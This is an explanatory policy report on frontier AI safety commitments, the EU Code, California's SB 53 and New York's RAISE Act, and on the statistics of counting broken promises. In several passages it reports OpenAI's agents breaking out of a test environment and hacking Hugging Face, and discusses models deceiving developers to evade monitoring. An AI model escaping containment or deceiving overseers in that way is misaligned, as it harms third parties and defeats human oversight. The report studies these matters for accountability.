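# Shortfalls in frontier AI safety commitments from 2023 to 2026 and the effect of transparency laws

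## What AI developers promised from 2023 on, and what counts as falling short

Frontier AI safety commitments are published statements in which the companies that build the most capable AI models promise to follow safety practices, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or holding it back when the safeguards are not ready. Companies began making them in July 2023, in an agreement with the White House, and for two years little besides the risk to their reputations held companies to them. Then the European Union, California and New York wrote some of the same practices into law. The question is whether companies fell short more or less often between 2023 and 2026, and how much of any change the laws can explain.

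Yearly counts of broken promises are hard to compare because the promises, the models and the people watching all changed. The promises of 2023 filled a few pages, and the same companies later published long policies of their own and then revised them. When Anthropic (2026) explained a rewrite of its safety policy, it recalled that large language models were essentially chat interfaces in September 2023, whereas by early 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on their own. A promise to test a model for dangerous abilities therefore requires far more testing than it once did. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) describes a research literature on the companies' policies that grew up after 2024, including one assessment that graded twelve companies against 65 criteria. It also describes a nonprofit, The Midas Project, that logs edits to company policies, announced or not.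 More people looking will find more shortfalls even if companies behave as before.

### Frontier developers, safety frameworks and system cards

A frontier developer is a company whose AI models are among the most capable in existence. Governments and companies have defined the frontier differently. The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) limits its promises about particular models to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and includes GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. The commitments signed at Seoul a year later cover models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. So a company that releases a model only as good as the best on the market has promised a public report under the Seoul wording, but perhaps nothing under the White House wording. If "current" means July 2023, the White House wording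 covers nearly every large model released since then, but if the frontier moves with the market, it covers only models more powerful than all existing ones.

A safety framework is a developer's standing document on how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. Most consist of if-then promises. The developer names an ability that would make a model dangerous, says how it will test for that ability, lists the safeguards it must have in place if the tests come back positive, and says what it will do if the safeguards are not ready. In the October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), for example, one threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training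 make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that crosses it needs "ASL-3" (AI Safety Level 3) protections against misuse and against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Safety frameworks differ in how much they commit companies to do. The non-profit evaluator METR, which introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, compared the twelve that existed in December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve include some safeguards on deployment, but only nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Because a company that never promised to halt cannot break that promise, it is risky to rank companies by how many promises they have broken.

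A system card, also called a model card, is the safety report a developer publishes with a particular model. The framework contains the rules, and outsiders can check the card for signs that the company followed them for that release. A missing or late card is among the easiest shortfalls to spot, since anyone can check whether the card was published by the model's release date.

### The voluntary promises in order

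On 21 July 2023 seven companies agreed to the White House commitments. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, list them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies made eight promises:

- to have people inside and outside the company attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming)
- to share information about risks with each other and with governments
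- to protect unreleased model weights
- to reward outsiders who find flaws
- to help users recognise AI-generated audio and images
- to publish a report on each significant new model in scope
- to prioritise research on societal risks
- to build AI that helps with society's largest problems

The sixth promise, the one behind system cards, is the most specific of the eight because the companies said what the reports should contain: the safety evaluations they had run, the model's important limitations, its effects on matters such as fairness, and the results of adversarial testing. The seventh and eighth promises are so broad that it is hard to imagine what would break them. Ee and O'Brien noted that the companies promised to test their models but did not say how the results would affect the decision to release them.

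Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

A week later, on 19 September, Anthropic (2023) published the first company framework. It promised to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet its own safety standards. It also promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (roughly, training effort adjusted for better methods) and also every three months. OpenAI (2023) published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December, and Google DeepMind adopted a broadly similar document.

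The widest promise came at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, when 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", held in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

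The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also says that companies' approaches "may evolve in the future", provided the companies publicly explain any change and give their reasons. A later rewrite therefore does not by itself break the commitments.

Four more companies, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris deadline (MLex, 2025). In the run-up to the summit, OpenAI (2025) published a progress report citing its December 2023 framework as evidence that it was managing frontier risk.

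### Shortfall, breach and weakening

A commitment is any published statement in which a developer binds itself to a safety practice, however strong or weak the wording. Zhu counts everything from "must" to "may". Zhu also counts present-tense descriptions of what a company does, reasoning that "we test our models" amounts to a standing promise when it appears in a policy document.

A *shortfall* is any commitment that a company has not met, whether it missed a deadline, never produced a promised document or acted against the commitment's terms. For example, all sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments promised to publish a framework by February 2025, but six were missing from METR's list of published frameworks in December 2025.

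A *breach* is conduct contrary to a commitment in force at the time. It remains alleged unless the company admits it or an authority finds that it occurred. In October 2024, Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) disclosed that the company had completed a set of evaluations three days later than its three-month schedule required. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges other lapses from the same review. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as taking many answers and keeping the best. Tests in one domain had not been designed to show the safety margin that the policy described. Anthropic itself discovered the lapses and judged that they posed minimal risk. An outsider could hardly have noticed a three-day slip in an internal testing schedule.

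A *weakening* is a revision that makes a commitment narrower, vaguer or less binding, or removes it. Under Zhu's useful test, a change is material only if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold, who must act, how strongly the company is bound, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a result. The best-known example came in February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's 2023 pause promise. Anthropic had described that promise in *Responsible Capability Scaling* as perhaps the most notable part of its policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) turned the strongest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, explaining that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others pressed on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

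Observers disagree about whether this change weakened the commitment or broke it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely consider it broken. They can point to version 1.0, in which Anthropic said it could envisage a "substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up recklessly, and otherwise expected most updates to be incremental. But version 1.0 also allowed Anthropic to change the policy if the board approved after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that helps oversee the company) and Anthropic published the change before acting on it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, add that from the second version on, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. They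 read the pause promise as having been conditional for some time before it was removed, though they grant that Anthropic let people believe otherwise.

The removal fits the definition of a weakening better than that of a breach. The company would have committed a breach if it had trained or released a model past a threshold, without the required safeguards, while the promise was in force. But the critics' complaint still applies. If a company makes a promise for a hard case and withdraws it before that case arrives, people who relied on the promise are no better off than if the company had broken it.

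Anthropic also signed the Seoul commitments, which contain much the same promise not to develop or deploy a model if its risks cannot be kept below the thresholds. The clause that lets approaches evolve covers that promise too, and Anthropic did at least what the clause calls for by publishing its reasons at length. A company that loosened its framework without any public explanation would fall short of the Seoul commitments even if its own framework allowed the change.

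### What a rewrite does to the count

The evaluation that ran three days late shows how revisions can distort a trend. In the same October 2024 update, Anthropic lengthened the interval between routine evaluations from three months to six. If it had kept testing three days after every three-month mark, the same conduct would have counted as about four breaches a year under the old wording and none under the new, because each evaluation would have been nearly three months early.

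Anthropic said it made the change because a tight schedule produces rushed and worse tests, and it may well be right. "Weakening" here refers to the change in the text, whether or not that change was wise. The only problem is that the change would look like better behaviour on a graph of breaches per year.

New promises create more chances to fall short. Version 3.0 dropped the pause but added a duty to publish a Risk Report, an overall assessment of the dangers of the company's models, every three to six months, and each report could be late. A company that promises more can therefore look worse on a count of shortfalls than a rival that promises little.

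Williams and Freund came to think that dropping the pause promise was better than keeping one Anthropic would not have honoured. This is partly because, if Anthropic had kept the promise and used the escape clause in its footnote to go ahead anyway, it would have had a motive to argue that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot. They also report Anthropic's argument that when crossing a threshold triggers very costly safeguards or a halt, a company has a motive not to declare that its model has crossed it. If these arguments are right, some weakenings replace hidden breaches with open admissions, and a fall in breaches accompanied by a rise in weakenings could mean more candour or, equally, lower standards. The two numbers alone cannot show which, but reporting only the fall in breaches would leave out the change that needs explaining.

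To decide whether a developer breached its framework, an auditor needs the version in force on the day of the conduct. Zhu points out that an auditor who works only from the current version accepts every unannounced change as part of the baseline.

### Timeline, July 2023 to January 2027

| Date | Voluntary promises | Legal duties |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies agree to the White House commitments | |
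| 12 September 2023 | Eight more companies join them | |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first company framework | |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework (beta) | |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments | |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic admits lapses and issues version 2.0 | |
| February 2025 | Four more companies sign; the Seoul deadline falls at the Paris summit | |
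| July 2025 | | EU Code of Practice appears, a voluntary way to show compliance with binding duties in the AI Act |
| 1 January 2026 | | California's SB 53 takes effect |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pause promise in version 3.0 | |
| 1 January 2027 | | New York's RAISE Act takes effect |

In 2023 the White House signatories said they intended their promises to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, but they did not say whose regulations would count. A company could argue that some of its 2023 promises lapsed once SB 53 or the EU's rules covered the same issues. If so, a late system card in 2026 might fall short of a law, the company's own framework, or neither.

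## What the EU Code, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require

A developer that publishes a system card three weeks after releasing a model may have broken a law, only its own promise, or neither. This depends on where the company offers the model, how much computing power went into training it, and how much revenue the company earns. The rules come from California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the EU's AI Act, which has an accompanying voluntary Code of Practice.

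All three rely mainly on disclosure. Developers must write down how they manage severe risks, publish certain documents or give them to an official body, and report serious incidents. None of the three sets a level of danger at which every company must stop.

### The EU's binding Act and voluntary Code

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company has its headquarters. The Code, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, describes in detail how a company can comply with part of the Act. Companies that decline to sign the Code must still comply with the Act.

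Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Models with "systemic risk" are subject to stricter requirements. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, but it may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

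Article 55 requires companies to evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Code's chapter on safety and security is much more detailed. A signatory writes a safety framework with criteria for the risks it will accept, and proceeds with a model only if the risks meet those criteria. It sends a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office by the time of release. It also brings in independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when it cannot find qualified ones.

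*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that deadlines for reporting incidents vary with severity. Under the Code, a first report is due within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

Signatories to the EU Code must give the AI Office their frameworks and model reports, but they need to publish only summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risk. Outsiders who count late documents will therefore miss delays that the AI Office can see.

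Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta was still bound by Article 55 and had to convince the Commission in some other way that it complied. No Chinese developer appeared on the list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025.

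The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for breaking them until 2 August 2026. The Commission said that during that year it would not regard signatories as having broken the Code merely because they had not yet carried out all of it, so a company could fall short without any official body saying so. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

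Fines under Article 101 can now reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, and can restrict or withdraw it from the market. These penalties are for breaches of the Act. A signatory that ignores the Code loses its easiest way of showing compliance, but the Commission would still have to establish that the company had breached the Act itself.

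### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

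Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The report is due by the time the model is released, and a system card containing the same information is enough. A large developer that publishes its card three weeks after releasing a model over the threshold has therefore broken the law. Using a model inside the company does not count as release, and neither does letting outsiders use it mainly to evaluate it.

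"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

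SB 53's central duty is for each large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for its frontier models. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. The law lets the company choose its approach, but failing to follow the published framework is a violation. If a framework included a three-month testing schedule like Anthropic's from 2023, missing it by three days would expose the company to a fine. In September 2026 The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had breached this duty by not publishing risk assessments it had committed to, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

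A company may still change its framework at any time. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any materially modified version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change. The law does not define "material" or set a standard for the justification. It also lets a company act on a change before publishing it, which is looser than Anthropic's 2023 promise to publish changes first. A company can therefore lawfully weaken its framework if it explains the change in time, but failing to explain it is a violation, so silent revision is riskier than it was.

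Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not make them about whether they are following their frameworks. Good-faith statements are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify what they remove and keep the full version for five years.

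Only California's Attorney General can sue under SB 53, for up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. The text does not specify how to count violations, for example whether a missing report is one violation or a new one each day. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a frontier developer with revenue of $400 million that skips its report breaks SB 53 but faces no fine under it.

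### Which incidents California leaves out

Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The term covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alteration or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury
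- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk (deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count)

Many incidents fall outside this list. If a thief copies the weights of a company's best model and nobody is hurt, the company has no duty to report the theft as a critical safety incident, even though the thief can use the model for years. Nor does a company have to report a model that escapes from a test environment and breaks into another firm's computers, unless someone is injured, the damage reaches the catastrophic level or the deception clause applies. Near misses are also outside the list, and reporting is optional for models below the threshold.

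SB 53's exclusions mattered within its first year. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. By contrast, the EU Code's five-day reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches applies even if no one is hurt.

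SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers contains a second, wider definition of a safety incident. It includes theft of model weights that leads only to property damage, and it covers foundation models (broad, general-purpose models) of any size, not only those above the threshold. This definition determines which employees the law protects, namely those responsible for handling such incidents, but it does not require the company to report anything. A protected employee can take evidence of a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, or of a violation of SB 53, to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate.

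Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from public records requests. The office does not have to produce its first anonymised report on incidents until 1 January 2027, so the public had no official tally throughout 2026.

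### New York's RAISE Act

New York's final law is less strict than the bill it first passed. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes, and she signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The June version applied to models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also barred large developers from releasing models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have set a kind of minimum standard.

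The amendment replaced most of that with California's wording. It adopted the $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum fines to a tenth, or $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The final text omits the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

The remaining provisions of the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely match SB 53, including the 30-day rule for justifying changes and the four kinds of critical safety incident. New York will therefore miss the same incidents as California, but it will learn of the others sooner because developers must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Both laws have the same 24-hour rule for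 imminent danger.

New York also gives its officials more authority and resources. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator, receives the reports, and large developers share its costs. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that names its owners and contact people. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. Frameworks must describe "in detail" how the company handles each of the ten subjects, while California requires only a description of its approach. The office must approve any schedule for internal-use summaries other than the quarterly one. It can also write new rules on reporting and publication, so it could ask for more information without new legislation. Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower chapter.

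The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table sets out the three regimes as they stood on 5 December 2026.

| | EU AI Act and Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | Over 10^25 operations, as a presumption of systemic risk | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold for the fullest duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Safety framework | Code signatories send it to the AI Office | Large developers publish and follow it | Large developers publish and follow it |
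| Report on a new model | To the AI Office by release | Public, by release | Public, by release |
| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days, to the AI Office | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, to the new state office; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
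| Fines possible from | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Time enforceable by 5 December 2026 | About four months | About eleven months | None |

No regulator could levy fines under these rules in 2025, so fines could have affected company conduct that year only if companies anticipated them. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

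### Models below the threshold

Both state laws define a frontier model as one trained with a very large amount of computing. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 4 December 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year were trained with under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Better training methods can produce a more capable model from the same amount of computing, so a fixed threshold covers fewer of the best models over time.

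SB 53 adds the original training run to any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward for good results), so a base model that took 7 × 10^25 operations and another 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning would cross the threshold with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. But Anthropic's figure seems to include those later stages too. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed to a clarification to that effect from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. Another commenter in the thread, Vladimir Nesov, made an informed guess that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, were above the threshold, and that several earlier Opus models were below it. Anthropic has not published a list.

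Anthropic is almost certainly still a frontier developer, because a company qualifies by training, or starting to train, a single model above the threshold, even if that model is not on sale. But most of the duties apply to particular models, and SB 53 requires release reports and incident reports only for frontier models. If Anthropic released a model below the threshold without a system card, it would break its own promises but probably not SB 53's reporting rule.

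The law requires a framework for frontier models, but a company may write one that covers all its models. No court has settled whether the company must then follow the framework for its other models. The Attorney General could argue that failing to follow any part of it is a violation. The company could reply that the required framework exists to manage catastrophic risk, which the law defines in terms of frontier models alone.

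An outsider usually cannot tell whether a model is above the training-computation threshold, because SB 53 does not require companies to publish how much computation they used. When a model card is late, a watchdog may therefore be unable to tell whether the company broke the law. A company that believes its model is exempt has no duty to say so.

The drafters expected the definition to become outdated. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider, among other things, whether people outside the company can verify that a model meets the definition. The legislature would have to make any change to the law. The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 operations covers more models, and the Commission can also designate a model below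 it based on the model's abilities. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is presumed to be covered by the EU rules but is exempt from most duties under California's.

### The argument over SB 53's design

Critics of SB 53 say that it verifies nothing. Companies assess their own models, summarise the results and decide what to redact. Large developers must report how far outside evaluators took part, but they can lawfully report that none did. An earlier draft included independent audits starting in 2030 and a lower revenue threshold for large developers. A California Assembly committee analysis lists both among the provisions removed to meet opponents' concerns. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

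Critics also object that the law sets no minimum standard. A framework can put its danger thresholds very high, or describe its safeguards so loosely that no conduct would contradict them. The law gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks, because a developer that wrote "we will pause" can be fined for not pausing, while one that wrote "we will consider appropriate measures" runs little risk of a fine.

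The main defence of SB 53 is that it makes a company's own promises enforceable. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow, and credits it with holding developers to their safety commitments. This argument has some merit. Until 2026, a company that broke its framework risked bad publicity. Now it also risks a lawsuit in which the state could demand internal documents, and its safety staff can report to the Attorney General with legal protection. The law also requires large developers without a framework to write one.

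In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that governments know too little about AI risks to write good technical rules but cannot safely wait until they know more. In their view, SB 53 lets companies, which have the expertise, design their own safeguards, makes them disclose evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check it. They concede that the checking is underdeveloped, and say California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The report has close ties to the field it assesses, since one of its writers has moved to Anthropic and another to the Office of Emergency Services.

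The enforceability argument works well for promises that include a date or a number, and poorly for the rest. The state can act against a company that tests later than it promised, but can do almost nothing about one that promised only to use its judgement. The law lets companies decide how specific to make their promises, so its effect depends on what they choose.

After the Hugging Face attack, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to extend it to frontier models still in training or evaluation. The proposal would require developers to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass a third party's security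 and compromise its confidential information. It would catch a repeat of July's attack but would not add audits or minimum standards.

In November 2026 the Governor of California announced plans for state-set baseline safety standards, independent testing and wider incident reporting, in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The version of SB 53 in force in December 2026 contained none of these. Illinois had already gone further on audits with SB 315, signed in July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028.

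## What a before-and-after comparison can and cannot detect

The simplest way to judge these laws is to count the shortfalls that became public in the year before a law took effect, count them again in the year after, and compare. But the number of recorded shortfalls depends on three things at once:

recorded shortfalls = exposure × true shortfall rate × detection rate

Exposure is the number of occasions on which a company could fall short, such as a model release or a report deadline. The true shortfall rate is the share of those occasions on which it does. The detection rate is the share of shortfalls that become publicly known. Lawmakers want to lower the true shortfall rate, but nobody observes it directly, and exposure and the detection rate were changing too.

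### How the record can rise while companies behave better

Suppose companies release 100 models in the year before a law takes effect and fall short on 20 of them, and outsiders notice 30% of those shortfalls. The public record contains 6 cases. The next year companies fall short on only 12 of 100 releases, but the law makes them publish more documents, more people read those documents, and outsiders notice 60% of the shortfalls. The record for that year contains 7.2 cases on average. Actual shortfalls fell by 40%, but recorded cases rose by 20%. These numbers are invented, as are the others in the table.

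| Invented case | Releases | True shortfalls | Detection rate | Recorded shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year before the law | 100 | 20 | 30% | 6 |
| Better conduct, better detection | 100 | 12 | 60% | 7.2 |
| The same, with twice as many releases | 200 | 24 | 60% | 14.4 |
| Unchanged conduct, worse detection | 100 | 20 | 15% | 3 |

In the last row, companies behave exactly as before, but the number of recorded shortfalls halves because outsiders find fewer of them. SB 53 probably raises detection on balance, since it sets a publication date that anyone can check and protects some employees who report violations. But it may lower detection in some cases. Anthropic faced no risk of a fine when it admitted in October 2024 that it had run some tests three days late. A company that can now be fined for the same lapse has a reason not to disclose it.

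A reporting law in Britain shows how much the number of reported incidents can diverge from the number that occur. From May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) required organisations to report serious leaks of personal data to the regulator. The British regulator received 1,700 notifications in June 2018, compared with about 360 to 390 a month before, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO receives record number of breach notifications*. Annual notifications rose from 3,311 to 13,840, according to ITPro's *Businesses more reliant on ICO as data breach reports explode*.

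British organisations are unlikely to have become four times as careless in a year, and in a government survey the share of businesses that had noticed a cyber breach or attack in the previous twelve months fell from 43% to 32%. The responsible ministry, DCMS, partly credited the new law in *Businesses and charities urged to take action to prevent cyber attacks* (2019). The full report, *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2019* (2019), was more cautious. It called better security one plausible explanation, and noted that computer misuse against individuals had also fallen, from about 1.5 million incidents to about 1 million. The GDPR did not require individuals to secure their home computers, so something else may have caused both falls. The interviews took place between October and December 2018, so about half of the twelve months they covered came before the law. The survey included attacks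 of every kind, even phishing emails, so it is only roughly comparable with the regulator's count. Still, the regulator's count alone would have suggested that the GDPR made things much worse.

An analyst can avoid part of this problem by counting only shortfalls that outsiders could always see, such as late system cards. But companies have the most reason to keep promises that outsiders can check, so this count may make them look more reliable than they are. It would also leave out missed internal tests and weak security.

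Researchers could also estimate the detection rate from an episode in which some companies suddenly came under much closer scrutiny for reasons unrelated to their conduct. If close scrutiny found 10 old shortfalls at these companies and ordinary attention had found 3 at similar ones, then ordinary attention detected at most 30% of shortfalls, since even close scrutiny misses some. The attention OpenAI received after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 cannot be used for this estimate, because the company's own conduct prompted it.

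### How little a few cases can tell

Even if exposure and detection had stayed fixed, small numbers would make a real change hard to detect. Suppose the record held 12 shortfalls in one year and 8 in the next, a fall of a third. *Bayesian index of superiority and the p-value of the conditional test* (Doi, 2016) describes a standard test for such a pair of counts. The test holds the total at 20 and calculates how the cases would divide between the years if nothing had changed, so that each case was equally likely to fall in either year.

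Of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 tosses, 263,950 contain eight heads or fewer, a probability of 0.25. Twelve or more heads is just as likely, so the combined probability is 0.50. If companies had not changed at all, a gap at least as large as the one between 12 and 8 would therefore appear about half the time. *Robust statistical inference for the matched net benefit* (2020), which gives the same doubling rule, also cites critics who say that this exact test produces needlessly large probabilities. The usual large-sample approximation gives 0.37 for the same counts, which is still weak evidence of a change.

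If there were 12 cases before, the number would have to drop to 3 for the probability of so large a change arising by chance to fall below the conventional 5% threshold. With ten times as many cases, that probability would be below 1% for a fall from 120 to 80, which is a drop of a third, the same as from 12 to 8.

When counts are small, a comparison can also miss a real improvement. If the actual number of shortfalls fell from 20 to 12, and outsiders had a 30% chance of finding each one in both years, there would still be almost a one-in-four chance that the number of recorded cases stayed level or rose. An unchanged count is therefore weak evidence that a law had no effect.

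The test Doi describes can account for exposure, which here is the number of releases in each year. Suppose the 12 shortfalls came from 40 releases in the first year and the 8 came from 80 in the second. If the shortfall rate had not changed, about two-thirds of the shortfalls should have fallen in the second year, and the probability of a split at least this far from two-thirds is about 0.03. The same two counts can be almost worthless or fairly strong evidence depending on the number of releases, so a tally of shortfalls is incomplete without it.

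All this assumes the cases are independent. If one company released four models in a year and published every system card late, that would add four cases to the record, but they might share a single cause, such as an understaffed team. Twenty cases from three companies therefore contain less information than twenty cases from twenty companies.

### What else changed around the start dates

A comparison that splits time at 1 January 2026 assumes that companies did nothing about SB 53 before that date. But in mid-November 2025, Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) reported that companies were already working through compliance questions, such as how to protect trade secrets. On 19 December, Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) announced the document the company had written to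 meet the law. A simple count would put that document in the "before" period and so would not treat it as an effect of SB 53.

Preparation for a law can also distort a comparison in the law's favour. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (Fenaroli, 2026) uses the example of Medicare Part D, the American prescription drug programme. People who knew that coverage was coming may have put off buying drugs until it began, which would have lowered spending beforehand and made the later rise look bigger than it was. An AI company could likewise hurry out a model with a thin system card in December, or loosen its framework before it had to justify the change. The following year would then look better.

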